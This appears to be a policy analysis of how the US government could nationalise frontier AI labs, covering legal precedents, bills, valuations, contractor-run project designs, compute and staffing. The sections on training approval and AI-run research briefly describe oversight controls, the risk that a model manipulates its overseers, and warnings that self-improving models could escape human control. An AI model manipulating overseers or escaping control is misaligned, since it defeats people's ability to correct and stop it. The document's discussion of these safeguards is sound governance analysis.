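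Without the owners' consent, the American government would have to use eminent domain, its power of compulsory purchase. A 1931 act lets it take title to land immediately by depositing its own estimate of the price, with any dispute over the price settled later. It could acquire a data centre this way if Congress had approved the project. It can also use any patented invention and leave the owner to sue for payment. But neither power lets it take a company's shares or obtain the model weights, which labs protect as trade secrets.

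Congress would therefore have to write a special law, as it did for the railways of the north-eastern United States. Penn Central and several smaller lines had gone bankrupt in the early 1970s. A 1973 act set up an agency to decide which lines to keep and a new company, Conrail, to run them. On 1 April 1976 the lines passed to Conrail before anyone had settled what they were worth. The bankrupt companies received Conrail securities with a federal guarantee. The Supreme Court had accepted the scheme because the companies could sue the government for any shortfall.

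The government took nearly five more years to settle with Penn Central, for about $2.1 billion. A law for AI labs could likewise transfer a company in a day and leave the price to be settled later. Congress would then be committing the country to a price it wouldn't know for years, which is a bigger gamble with a frontier lab than with a bankrupt railway.

### Seizure that leaves the owners in place

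Woodrow Wilson took over the railways in December 1917 under a power Congress had granted the year before to take control of transport systems in wartime. The companies kept legal title. A law of March 1918 set their yearly payment at their average operating income over the three years to June 1917, roughly $900 million for the whole industry. The government ran the railways at a loss, and by the time it returned them in 1920, federal control had cost the Treasury more than $1 billion.

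Congress could not easily use that formula for a frontier lab. A three-year average worked for railways because their income was fairly steady. The German investor site aktiencheck reported in *Anthropic Aktie auf Rekordhoch* (2026) that Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to about $17 billion a year later, but that it still made a loss. An average of past profits would give its owners nothing, and they would claim compensation for the growth they expected to miss. The courts might side with them, since compensation for temporary use is normally based on the property's market rent.

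A government that seizes a company may also have to pay for losses caused by its own decisions. In 1943, officials took over the Pewee Coal Company's mines to prevent a strike, then ordered a change in pay that added to the company's losses. The Supreme Court held in 1951 that the government had to cover the extra loss. If the government ran an AI lab for military purposes and turned away its paying customers, it could face a similar claim for a much larger sum.

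### Taking over companies in trouble

A conservator runs a company in place of its directors and shareholders. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two private companies that Congress had created to support mortgage lending, were close to failure in the summer of 2008. In July Congress passed a law that let their regulator take over as conservator on specified grounds, including too little capital and the directors' consent. The regulator did so in September, after both boards had agreed.

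The Treasury promised to cover the companies' losses. In return, it received preferred shares and the right to buy 79.9% of the ordinary shares for almost nothing. Existing shareholders kept their shares but no longer had a say in how the companies were run. The Treasury put in about $191 billion, and the companies had paid it about $300 billion in dividends by 2019. Shareholders challenged the terms, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that the regulator had not exceeded its powers.

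Conservatorship gives a government a great deal of control for its money, but no American regulator can impose it on AI labs. The usual ground, a lack of capital, would not apply to a company that had just raised $81 billion. Congress could write different grounds, such as losing control of a dangerous model. Courts might then defer less to the government, because the owners of a financially healthy lab would be losing something valuable.

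The US government became the majority owner of General Motors through bankruptcy. It lent the company about $50 billion from a fund that Congress had set up to rescue "financial institutions", after a bill for the car industry had failed in the Senate. In July 2009 a new company bought the good assets, and the Treasury took 60.8% of it. The old shareholders got almost nothing, and taxpayers eventually lost about $11 billion. The courts never settled whether a carmaker counted as a financial institution. The government can apply emergency laws more broadly when the company needs the money and its managers don't want to sue.

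A crash in AI shares could open the same route. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders want the state to nationalise OpenAI and Anthropic if the markets reject them. By contrast, some progressives in the House of Representatives have drafted a resolution in preparation for a crash under which Congress would refuse additional funds to companies that AI losses had pushed towards insolvency, according to Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself'*. Applied strictly, that would also rule out a rescue on General Motors' terms, in which the public becomes the majority owner and the old shareholders lose their entire stake.

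### Reserving frontier AI to the state

Unlike all of these, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 nationalised a material and an activity instead of a company. A new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, owned all the fissile material in the country and nearly all the plants that made it. Fissile material is the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. Anyone who had produced it lost title to it and could claim compensation. The act made data on atomic weapons and fissile material secret from the moment of creation, even if no public money had gone into the work. It also abolished patents on inventions useful only for making fissile material or atomic weapons.

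Nationalising the nuclear industry under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 cost very little, since the army had built the industry with public funds and there was hardly anything private to buy. An equivalent law for AI might allow only the state to train models above a set amount of computation, but by then private investors would have spent hundreds of billions of dollars.

Whether they could claim that money back depends on what the state does with their property. In 1942 officials ordered gold mines to close so that miners would move to mining more useful metals. The Supreme Court held in 1958 that the government owed the owners nothing, because it had neither occupied the mines nor used them. It did have to pay for Pewee's coal mines, which it had taken over. By analogy, Congress might be able to ban private frontier training and owe the labs little. If the state then ran its own programme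 on their weights and in their data centres, it would owe them for both.

A cheap monopoly would therefore have to begin without the labs' models, a serious drawback for a government that wants to win a race. The secrecy rule would also be hard to copy, partly because much AI research is already public. In 1979 the government obtained a court order to stop *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere. The Supreme Court has never decided whether secrecy rules can bind private people who work out such information themselves.

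### The bills that mention nationalisation

A contributor to the Cairo Review reads the phrase "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" in a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn as an early sign of contingency planning. The phrase had already appeared in the US Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), which Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced on 29 September 2025 as S. 2938.

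The bill would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy. One of its eight tasks would be to develop options for government oversight, including nationalisation, in case artificial superintelligence seemed likely to arise. The department would also have 360 days to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight. The bill does not authorise or fund a takeover.

The bill's section on testing would have a more immediate effect. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to hand over code, training data and weights on request, so the state could hold a copy of every frontier model without owning any of the labs. Developers that refused could not release the model. The fine would be at least $1 million a day, or $365 million a year. That minimum is less than half a per cent of Anthropic's annualised revenue at the end of October 2026, so the ban on release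 would be the stronger deterrent.

It is uncertain whether the government would owe compensation for that copy. In a 1984 case about pesticides, the Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property, but also that a company gives up its data voluntarily if it submits the data knowing how the government may use it. A lab that handed over its weights in order to sell its product might have made the same kind of exchange. To argue for compensation, the lab would rely on a 2015 ruling, in which the Court refused to treat permission to sell raisins as a special benefit that the government could demand something in return for.

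Blackburn's discussion draft of March 2026 repeats the programme in sections 602 and 603. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favours light regulation, objects to both the study of nationalisation and the transfer of weights. In *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026), it points out that hackers broke into the Department of Energy's systems 159 times between 2010 and 2014, and in July 2025 broke into a plant that makes parts for nuclear weapons. These breaches are a good reason not to give the department custody of the weights, but they don't settle whether Congress should ask for a study.

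Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed transferring ownership without calling it nationalisation. His bill of June 2026, the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, would apply to AI companies with annual sales above $200 million, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). These companies would pay a one-time 50% tax in shares, and an independent commission would use the votes to block decisions it considered harmful. With half the votes, the commission would usually outvote scattered private shareholders, so the bill would come much closer to hard nationalisation than the 5% stake OpenAI has discussed.

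A tax also has a legal advantage, because the government does not have to compensate people for taxing them. Opponents would argue that a levy of half a company's stock is in effect a taking. They could add that the Constitution requires some taxes on property to be divided among the states by population. Sanders's staff may have had that rule in mind when they framed the levy as a tax on AI activity, as the headline of Thomson Reuters' *Sanders calls for tax on systemically important AI activity payable in equity* describes it.

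*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, puts the fund at $7 trillion, but half of OpenAI and Anthropic combined would be worth only about $1.5 trillion at early December prices. Most of the money would have to come from larger technology companies or from future growth.

In September Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would let the state confiscate assets and intellectual property involved in violations. Confiscation as a punishment requires no compensation. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026) describes a permanent ban on superintelligence, enforced by a new federal department. The state would acquire AI to disable it, and could not lawfully finish the project itself.

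Bills from this Congress that have not passed expire on 3 January 2027, when Democrats take control. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) predicts that sceptical Republicans will give AI legislation some support. But Trump could veto a takeover law, and overriding the veto would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

### What the owners could claim

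The Fifth Amendment to the Constitution forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation. Just compensation is normally the property's market value, the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller on the day of the taking. It is measured by what the owner loses, so the government would not have to pay more for a model because it believed the model would decide the next war. It also would not have to pay for an increase in price that its own plans had caused.

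Congress cannot reduce the compensation it owes by writing a low price into the law. In the 1880s it tried to take a lock and dam on the Monongahela River without paying for the owner's right to charge tolls. The Supreme Court held in 1893 that the owner was entitled to the value of that right and that courts set the compensation. Ackerman's proposal to pay the labs' owners nothing would require a constitutional amendment or a finding that they had forfeited their property. France's nationalisations of the 1980s paid generously, but even there the Constitutional Council rejected the first version of the law in January 1982, partly because it undervalued the shares.

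For a lab, the hardest question is going-concern value, which is how much more a working business is worth than its parts sold separately. When the government takes the land under a shop, it usually pays for the land and building but not for lost trade, because the owner can reopen elsewhere. During the Second World War, however, the Army took over an entire laundry in Omaha to do soldiers' washing. The company had no other plant, so it lost its customers. The Supreme Court ruled in 1949 that the government had to pay for the lost customer routes as well as the building and machines.

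A seized lab would resemble the laundry much more than the shop, because the state would want the whole working organisation. Paying second-hand prices for the servers would therefore not be enough. Government lawyers could reasonably reply that compensation covers only transferable value, as the Court also said in 1949, and that some of a lab's value lies in people who might not stay after a seizure.

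### A price for OpenAI and Anthropic

Anthropic's shares closed at $126.00 on 4 December 2026, giving the company a market value of about $1.66 trillion, according to aktiencheck. This excludes stock options and restricted stock, which a buyer of the whole company would also have to deal with. At the offer price of $83, Anthropic was worth $1.1 trillion without them and $1.5 trillion with them. Scaling the $1.5 trillion to the December price gives 1.5 × 126 ÷ 83, or about $2.3 trillion, which is somewhat too high because option holders must pay to exercise their options.

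OpenAI has no share price, but its finance chief confirmed a valuation of $1.25 trillion in November, excluding the new money it was raising, according to Journal du Net's *OpenAI lève 11 milliards de dollars pour une valorisation de 1 250 milliards* (2026). The new money would hardly change the net cost of buying the company, since the buyer would also get the cash.

Lawyers for the two sides could defend very different valuations. The low case below uses Anthropic's lowest share price since listing, $73.85 on 25 November (CNA, *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*), and OpenAI's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion (Nairametrics, *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation*, 2026). The high case adds 30% to the latest values, a common premium in takeovers, though a court might award less. The comparison assumes American defence spending of roughly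 $1 trillion a year.

| | Low | Latest values | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $1.3 trillion | $2.3 trillion | $3.0 trillion |
| OpenAI | $0.85 trillion | $1.25 trillion | $1.6 trillion |
| Both | $2.2 trillion | $3.5 trillion | $4.6 trillion |
| Years of defence spending | 2.2 | 3.5 | 4.6 |

The cost would depend heavily on the valuation date. Anthropic's share price rose by 71% in the nine days between its low and the December close, which added more than $900 billion to the fuller valuation. Before the listing, investors' estimates had fallen from as much as $2 trillion in early October to as little as $1.1 trillion in November, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). A judge asked to find the market value could hear expert witnesses defend very different figures.

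The General Motors and mortgage rescues together used about $240 billion, or 7% of the middle estimate. They are poor guides to the price of a lab because the owners' stakes in those companies were worth so little.

The state would also take on the labs' spending commitments and losses. Anthropic has committed to buying about $895 billion of computing capacity, according to aktiencheck. The state would have to either honour those contracts and receive the capacity, or pay to break them. OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, before counting the shares it gave employees, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. Losses at that rate would total about $44 billion a year.

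In return, the government would own two companies that it could keep running or sell. If it borrowed $3.5 trillion at 4%, the interest would be $140 billion a year, which commercial profits might eventually cover. If it closed the products to the public and kept the models for defence, it would lose the hundreds of millions of customers it had paid for.

### Why Google DeepMind is harder

Buying those two companies would leave Google DeepMind in private hands, so the state would not have a monopoly. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and merged it with its own research group, Google Brain, in 2023. The lab has no shares of its own, so there is no market price on which to base a valuation. Its models run inside Google's search engine, phones and office software. It trains them on chips that Google designs, in data centres that also serve Google's other businesses.

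The state would have to decide which assets count as part of the lab. If it took only the researchers' offices and the weights, it would have a model but not the machines to train the next one. If it took the data centres too, it would interrupt services that billions of people use. If the state split the lab from Google, Congress could order the company to keep supplying computing power during a transition, but the state would then depend on Google for that supply.

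When the government takes part of a property, it must pay for that part and for any damage to the rest. Alphabet, Google's parent company, first reached a market value of $4 trillion in January 2026. If the government took its AI lab at that valuation, each 1% of Alphabet's value lost through damage to the rest of the company would add $40 billion to the claim.

DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Congress cannot take property in Britain or transfer British employment contracts, so Washington would need the British government's agreement. xAI would also be hard to separate, because it has merged with SpaceX. In both cases, Washington could far more easily demand a copy of the weights and sign a contract for computing power, which would amount to soft nationalisation.

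### What the price does not include

Buying an AI company would not give the government the right to make its employees stay. The Thirteenth Amendment bans involuntary servitude, and American courts do not order people to keep working for an employer they want to leave. Courts may stop someone from taking trade secrets to a new job, but California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, does not enforce most contracts that bar former employees from working for a competitor.

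A purchase could encourage employees to leave. The roughly $600 billion difference between Anthropic's two December valuations consists of securities such as stock options and restricted stock, which technology companies usually use to pay staff. Employees receive much of this stock only after a period of service, which gives them a reason to stay. If the government paid it all out at once, thousands of employees would become rich and lose that reason at the same time. If it spread the payments over several years, some would stay for the money, but each would still have to agree to work for the new employer.

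## Hard nationalisation: organising and staffing a government project

The army commanded the Manhattan Project and owned its plants, but most of its staff worked for private companies or a university. A government that took over frontier AI could use the same arrangement so that it would not have to turn thousands of AI researchers into civil servants.

### How the army used contractors

The Army Corps of Engineers took charge of the American bomb programme in the summer of 1942, and Brigadier General Leslie Groves began leading the programme that September. He controlled the sites, the security and the money, and could claim scarce materials ahead of other war work. The army had never run chemical plants on such a scale, so it hired outside organisations to operate the main sites.

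| Operator | Site | Task |
|---|---|---|
| DuPont | Hanford, Washington | Building and running the reactors that made plutonium |
| Union Carbide | Oak Ridge, Tennessee | Enriching uranium by gaseous diffusion |
| Tennessee Eastman | Oak Ridge, Tennessee | Enriching uranium with electromagnets |
| University of California | Los Alamos, New Mexico | Designing and building the bomb |

DuPont worked for its costs plus a fee of one dollar, partly because critics had called it a "merchant of death" for its profits in the First World War. It gave up any patents from the work, and the government agreed to cover its liability.

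Contracts like these became the model for the government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO) laboratory. The state owns the site, the machines and whatever they produce. It sets the goals and pays the contractor's costs plus a fee, while the contractor hires the staff and manages the daily work. The state can change the operator without moving the machines or most of the staff, as it did in 1946 when General Electric replaced DuPont at Hanford. The Department of Energy still runs 16 of its 17 national laboratories this way.

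The Manhattan Project was hard nationalisation by the decision-rights test, even though it relied on contractors. DuPont kept its shareholders, hired its own engineers and could have turned the job down. But the army owned the reactors and the plutonium, and the government decided what to do with both. In a government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO) project for AGI, Anthropic or OpenAI could likewise keep its shareholders while working for a fee on models the state owned.

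### Merging the labs or building a new one

The government would first have to choose its operator. Merging the existing labs would bring in the best current models and the people who know how to improve them, but also several sets of software and hardware. At the end of 2025, Anthropic had Amazon chips with the computing power of about 500,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, on one campus in Indiana, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). It also rented Google and Nvidia chips. Engineers would have to do a lot of work before one training run could use all the labs' machines.

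A new laboratory could be secure from the first day, as Los Alamos was. But Los Alamos recruited physicists from universities, and no company was competing with it to build a bomb. A new AI lab would start behind the private ones and have to hire from them.

The state could also hire one lab as sole operator, which would be quicker but would leave its rivals free to continue. In any of these cases, the state would probably need a second contractor to run the data centres, because Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their compute and a contract with either lab would not include it.

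### A civilian or a military agency

The atomic programme passed from the army to the civilian Atomic Energy Commission at the start of 1947. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse recommends civilian oversight of an AGI project from the beginning, because AI will have many uses outside defence. The Pentagon has secure networks and a large budget, but if it ran the project, it would be both the developer of the most powerful models and their most demanding customer.

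The Department of Energy is a civilian department, but it already runs secret military work through its National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the design and production of nuclear warheads. Choosing a civilian department would therefore not prevent military control of the project. Whether the military controlled the project would depend more on who could give it tasks.

Kim also cites the Tennessee Valley Authority as a precedent. Congress created this federal corporation in 1933, after rejecting Henry Ford's bid for government factories and a dam on the Tennessee River. Advocates of this model want the government to take a larger role in managing computing capacity, electricity and data, along with AI models for fusion, codebreaking and defence. The Authority earns its income by selling electricity and employs its own staff, so an AI version would put researchers on the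 government payroll, which the Manhattan Project mostly avoided.

### Secure sites and custody of the weights

Hastings-Woodhouse assumes that the project's data centres would have no connection to outside networks. This would make theft harder, but it would also prevent the project from serving customers from the same machines.

The government has land for such sites. In July 2025 the Department of Energy chose four of its properties, including Oak Ridge, where companies could build AI data centres. The companies would own those data centres, whereas under a GOCO contract the government would own the machines.

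The weights would belong to the state too, and the operator's staff would work on them at the site without keeping a copy. That rule would be harder to enforce than it was for plutonium, because inspectors can detect missing plutonium by weighing the stock, but copying a file leaves the original in place. If the project began by improving a lab's existing model, the lab might also still have the earlier version.

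### Who could start or stop a training run

*Safety Features* gives its most detailed answers on the approval of training. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should centralise AGI development. Her design, which draws on interviews with specialists in AI safety and governance, would have Congress create a board of technical experts with binding authority. The project would need a supermajority of the board at each of four checkpoints:

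1. before pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from data;
2. before post-training, which shapes how the model behaves;
3. before the project's own staff use the model, for example to speed up research;
4. before the model gets more access to systems, data or compute.

At each checkpoint, the technical team would have to present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the next step is safe. If the team could not make that case, the project would have to stop there.

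In an emergency, any member of the technical staff could halt a training run through one senior colleague on duty. That colleague would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The person who called the halt might have to justify it within the hour. A longer pause would need approval from higher up, and the board would make the final decision. The president could also order an immediate halt. Hastings-Woodhouse compares the staff's power to the cord that any worker on a Toyota production line can pull to stop it.

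Under this design, teams would also report at regular intervals, after each set increase in compute, and whenever a model showed a listed ability. Auditors would check the safety work, and a separate group would estimate the risk of catastrophe. The people tracking China's progress would also work apart from the developers, who might exaggerate that progress to justify going faster. The Harrises, by contrast, want intelligence about rivals to help decide what the project builds.

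A board with binding powers would go further than its closest precedents. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees nuclear weapons sites, has up to five members, no more than three of whom may belong to the same party. The Department of Energy must respond to its recommendations but may reject them. Even a body with real power can have fragile independence. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission before the member's term ended. If a president could dismiss members of the AGI board in the same way, the board might be unable to maintain a veto in a serious disagreement with the president.

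The design leaves open who decides on release to the public, because none of the four checkpoints covers it and the board would judge only technical safety. Hastings-Woodhouse also accepts that nobody may be able to write a convincing safety case for very advanced models before they can be trained. Her rules would then cause long pauses, and a government that had launched the project to win a race would be under great pressure to weaken the rules.

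### What would happen to commercial products

Unlike the Manhattan Project, a merged AI project would begin with hundreds of millions of customers. The simplest arrangement would leave today's models with the companies and reserve the next generation for the state. But an AI lab's sales depend on its next model, and without it the lab's products would soon fall behind those of any foreign competitor. DuPont, by contrast, could keep selling nylon during the war because its sales did not depend on what Hanford produced.

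The state could license its models back to the companies once it had tested them. This would keep the companies' products current, but it would give officials a say over what every customer could buy. Licensing would also require computers outside the secure sites, because the public could not reach a model in a data centre with no outside connection.

### A monopoly without a takeover

A government might stop private frontier training without owning any labs. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks it might use the Defense Production Act to claim all the compute needed for the largest training runs, which would prevent anyone else from carrying one out. She adds that people dispute whether this would work, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

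Epoch AI's figures suggest that a government project would have to control far more than the labs' own chips to keep computing power from rivals. The world had perhaps 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025, and the five best-equipped developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google and Meta's AI labs) probably used less than half of them. A rival could try to rent some of the rest.

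The world's stock of AI compute is also growing quickly, and it roughly tripled in 2025. If the US government owned every chip at the start of such a year and bought no more, it would own only about a third of the compute by the end. To keep a monopoly, it would have to control new production each year, and it would have to pay for the chips it took. It also could not requisition data centres abroad, although it could bar American companies from exporting chips to them.

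### How close the Genesis Mission comes

In November 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), which calls for an AI effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The order puts the secretary of energy in charge of a shared platform that will link supercomputers, federal scientific data, specialised AI models and automated laboratories.

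The Genesis Mission aims to speed up science, and the order never mentions AGI. Darío Gil, who leads the programme, described it as "AI for something" (FedScoop, *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year*). Officials hope to double scientific productivity within a decade (Zhang, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, 2026). Gil told Axios that the programme should bring reliable quantum computers by 2028 and commercially viable fusion power in the 2030s (*What's next for the Genesis Mission*, 2026).

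The projects fit that description. In October 2026 the Department of Energy awarded $159 million to 12 of them, including a simulation of a fusion device and a system for managing geothermal reservoirs. The announcement, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026), uses "Super Intelligence" throughout as the administration's name for AI in general.

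| | Manhattan Project | *Safety Features* design | Genesis Mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | An atomic bomb | AGI, if the project can build it safely | Faster research in many fields |
| In charge | The army | The government, with a civilian board able to block training | The Department of Energy |
| Main facilities | State-owned | Under government control, ownership left open | National laboratories, plus companies' computers |
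| Operators | Companies and a university | Probably contractors | National laboratories, universities and companies |
| Private competitors | None | Possibly shut out by lack of compute | Free to continue |

The labs take part in the Genesis Mission as partners and suppliers. Eleven companies have pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing resources, including $1 billion from Nvidia, $200 million from OpenAI and $150 million each from Anthropic and Google, as reported in MeriTalk's *Tech Giants Commit $2.4B in AI, Computing Resources to Genesis Mission*. The programme depends on access to Silicon Valley's big AI supercomputers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026). These arrangements do not give the state a say over how the companies train or release their own models.

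Genesis could still become the basis for a harder form of nationalisation. According to Jamison (2026), in *The Genesis Mission*, it connects the 17 national laboratories, and the National Nuclear Security Administration's part includes classified AI development. The order also requires the secretary to write rules for vetting partners and for ownership of joint inventions. BISI's *The Genesis Mission and the Future of AI-Enabled Research* objects that the order itself has no public rules on intellectual property or on when officials may classify a model developed through the work. Those rules matter to AI companies, which could lose control of a jointly developed model if officials classified it.

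For now the programme has a weaker legal footing than the comparison implies. Gil said in June 2026 that it needed more money from Congress and a law to make it permanent (Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026)). Without that law, a later president could end it by revoking the order.

### How much compute a national project could reach

*How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), written for the research group Epoch AI, estimated what a more ambitious programme could achieve. It assumed that the government would pool private compute and spend as large a share of the economy as the Apollo programme did at its peak, about 0.8% of output, or $244 billion a year today.

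Their first method starts from three years of Apollo-scale spending. It sets aside a fifth of the money for costs other than hardware and assumes that each dollar buys 30% more computing power every year. In mid-2025 a dollar bought 2.2 × 10^10 operations a second. The training run lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, with the chips at 40% of full speed. A final factor of two allows for less precise arithmetic, which runs faster:

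0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10^10 × 8.64 × 10^6 × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10^29 operations

Berg and Ho's second method projects Nvidia's sales and gives about 27 million H100-equivalents in the United States, enough for roughly 3 × 10^29 operations. Their final estimate is 2 × 10^29 by the end of 2027. That is about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, and 500 times the largest training run known when they wrote. They think a national project could reach that scale around two years ahead of the existing trend.

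The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts of power, more than New York City uses on average. Large power plants have often taken about five years to build, but Berg and Ho believe that gas plants already planned for 2027 could supply enough if the government gave the project priority. They also suggest requisitioning electricity from nearby plants under the Defense Production Act, although the legal authority to do so has lapsed.

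They acknowledge other reasons for doubt. A war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips just when the government most wanted them. A lab also has to run many smaller experiments before it risks a huge training run, and extra money can't shorten all of that work.

Private spending has since overtaken their budget. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on capital investment in 2026, according to Financial Times figures reported by Tom's Hardware. This is three times the Apollo-scale budget, though it covers the whole world and includes ordinary cloud services. MeriTalk puts the federal commitment to Genesis at $5 billion. With the companies' pledges, the total is $7.4 billion, about 1% of what the four firms planned to spend in one year.

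More public money might therefore achieve little by itself. An extra $244 billion would equal about a third of the four companies' planned spending. If chip factories were already at full capacity, much of that money would push up prices. Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of AI chips had risen about 30% by May 2026.

The state would contribute mainly by pooling compute now divided among competitors. If the top five developers used just under half of 16 million H100-equivalents, they had at most 8 million together, and OpenAI had about 1.7 million of those. Pooling would have given one project up to 4.7 times OpenAI's compute, close to the four- to fivefold gain that Berg and Ho expect from consolidation. But those machines were also serving customers and running other research, so a single training run could use them all only if the other work stopped.

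The hardware in Berg and Ho's estimate may exist earlier than they expected. If the world's operating stock of AI chips tripled again in 2026, as Epoch AI's growth figures suggest, it would reach about 48 million H100-equivalents by year-end. Their 27 million would be 56% of that. A government could therefore need legal authority over the chips, and a way to power them in one place, more than money to buy them.

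### Pay, clearances and foreign researchers

Pooled computers would be of little use without people who know how to train a frontier model. Most federal salaries are capped just below $200,000 a year. To recruit top researchers for Meta's new lab in 2025, Mark Zuckerberg personally delivered soup to some of them, according to Epoch AI, and offered huge pay packages.

A GOCO contract would help because the operator sets the pay. Federal law still limits how much of one employee's pay a contractor can charge to the government, to roughly $670,000 in 2025. Agencies can make exceptions for scientists and engineers. Stock is harder to replace, because a contractor on a fixed fee would gain much less than a private lab if its models succeeded.

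Security clearances would exclude some people whatever the project paid. Normally only American citizens can hold one, and officials often take months to investigate an applicant. The think tank MacroPolo studied authors at a leading AI conference in 2022 and found that, among the top researchers at American institutions, about as many had earned their first degree in China as in the United States. Some have since become citizens, so the figure overstates how many would be ineligible. But the June 2026 letter on Fable 5, which cut off Anthropic's foreign employees, showed that the government would apply a nationality rule inside a lab without first making exceptions.

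The Manhattan Project employed many non-citizens, with mixed results. Enrico Fermi was still an Italian citizen when he led the team that built the first nuclear reactor. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came with the British delegation, passed details of the bomb to the Soviet Union. An AGI project could give non-citizens the less sensitive work. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests lighter clearance rules for a team developing ways to verify international agreements, because it would not need access to the most powerful models. Admitting non-citizens to the core training team would be much harder.

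### Resignations

Researchers can also influence a project by threatening to leave. Groves planned to commission the scientists at Los Alamos as army officers. Isidor Rabi and Robert Bacher, two leading physicists, objected. Bacher agreed to join but submitted a resignation that would take effect on the day the laboratory became military. The laboratory remained civilian throughout the war.

OpenAI's staff had even more leverage in November 2023. After the board dismissed Sam Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and he returned as chief executive within five days. The threat was credible because Microsoft offered them jobs and had the compute for their work. If the state controlled all the large data centres, researchers who resigned could not continue frontier work elsewhere in the country. They could still stop working, which might be enough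 to stall a project that relied on a few hundred of them.

How many staff would leave probably depends on whether they believe in the project's purpose. Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left the Manhattan Project for reasons of conscience. He resigned in late 1944, once it was clear that Germany was not close to a bomb. A wartime AGI project might keep its staff in the same way, but one that began with the government seizing their employer in peacetime would have a harder time persuading them to stay.

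Some researchers might stay if they could challenge decisions from inside. *Safety Features* includes a dissent procedure, modelled partly on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's, that lets a representative argue the case so the objector can stay anonymous. Existing law protects contractors' employees who report a "substantial and specific danger", but this is hard to prove for a model that has not yet caused harm.

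### Could AI replace the researchers?

The state would need far fewer of these people if AI could do the research itself. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that forthcoming models could automate AI research and improve themselves. If he is right, a government that held a lab's weights and data centres might be able to use the models to develop their successors after the employees left. Wang was predicting what models that did not yet exist could do, and he was warning that people could lose control of them, not recommending that a state use them this way.

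Results so far suggest that a lab could not run without its staff in 2026. OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined work that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities, and more than half of its successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human help, according to Help Net Security. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026), AI agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had originally worked on those questions rejected both results.

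Two cases are a small sample, and newer models have appeared since that test. Anthropic estimated in September that Claude was leading 26% of its AI research and development work under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The company used its own models to make the ratings, so the exact share is uncertain. Still, a government planning a takeover for 2028 could reasonably expect to need fewer researchers than one acting now.

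A government project would still need people who can check the AI's work. Hastings-Woodhouse estimates that if AI made research 30 times faster, the project might need at least 30 times as many hours of human review, and she would therefore put a hard limit on the acceleration. Many of the people best qualified to review the work already work at the labs, so mass resignations would leave the government short of reviewers just as it came to rely on the models.

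## Effects on speed, security and safety

A government that took over frontier AI might lose some of the people it most needed, so it would want large benefits in return. Supporters of a national project expect the country to reach AGI sooner, stop rivals from stealing it, and have time to make it safe. No state has run an AGI project, so nobody can check these claims by comparing results. The evidence comes from private labs, older state projects and expert judgement, and only a little of it consists of measurements.

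### Would a single project be faster?

Hard nationalisation could combine competing labs' chips for one training run. Berg and Ho estimated for Epoch AI that, with pooling and Apollo-scale spending, such a run would be about two years ahead of the existing trend. The state could also give the project priority for power plants, grid connections and permits.

Pooling is the only one of these advantages that requires the state to take over the labs' decisions. A government can offer private companies federal land, faster permits and priority for electrical equipment while leaving them in charge of their models. The extra speed from hard nationalisation therefore depends mostly on how much a single enormous training run helps.

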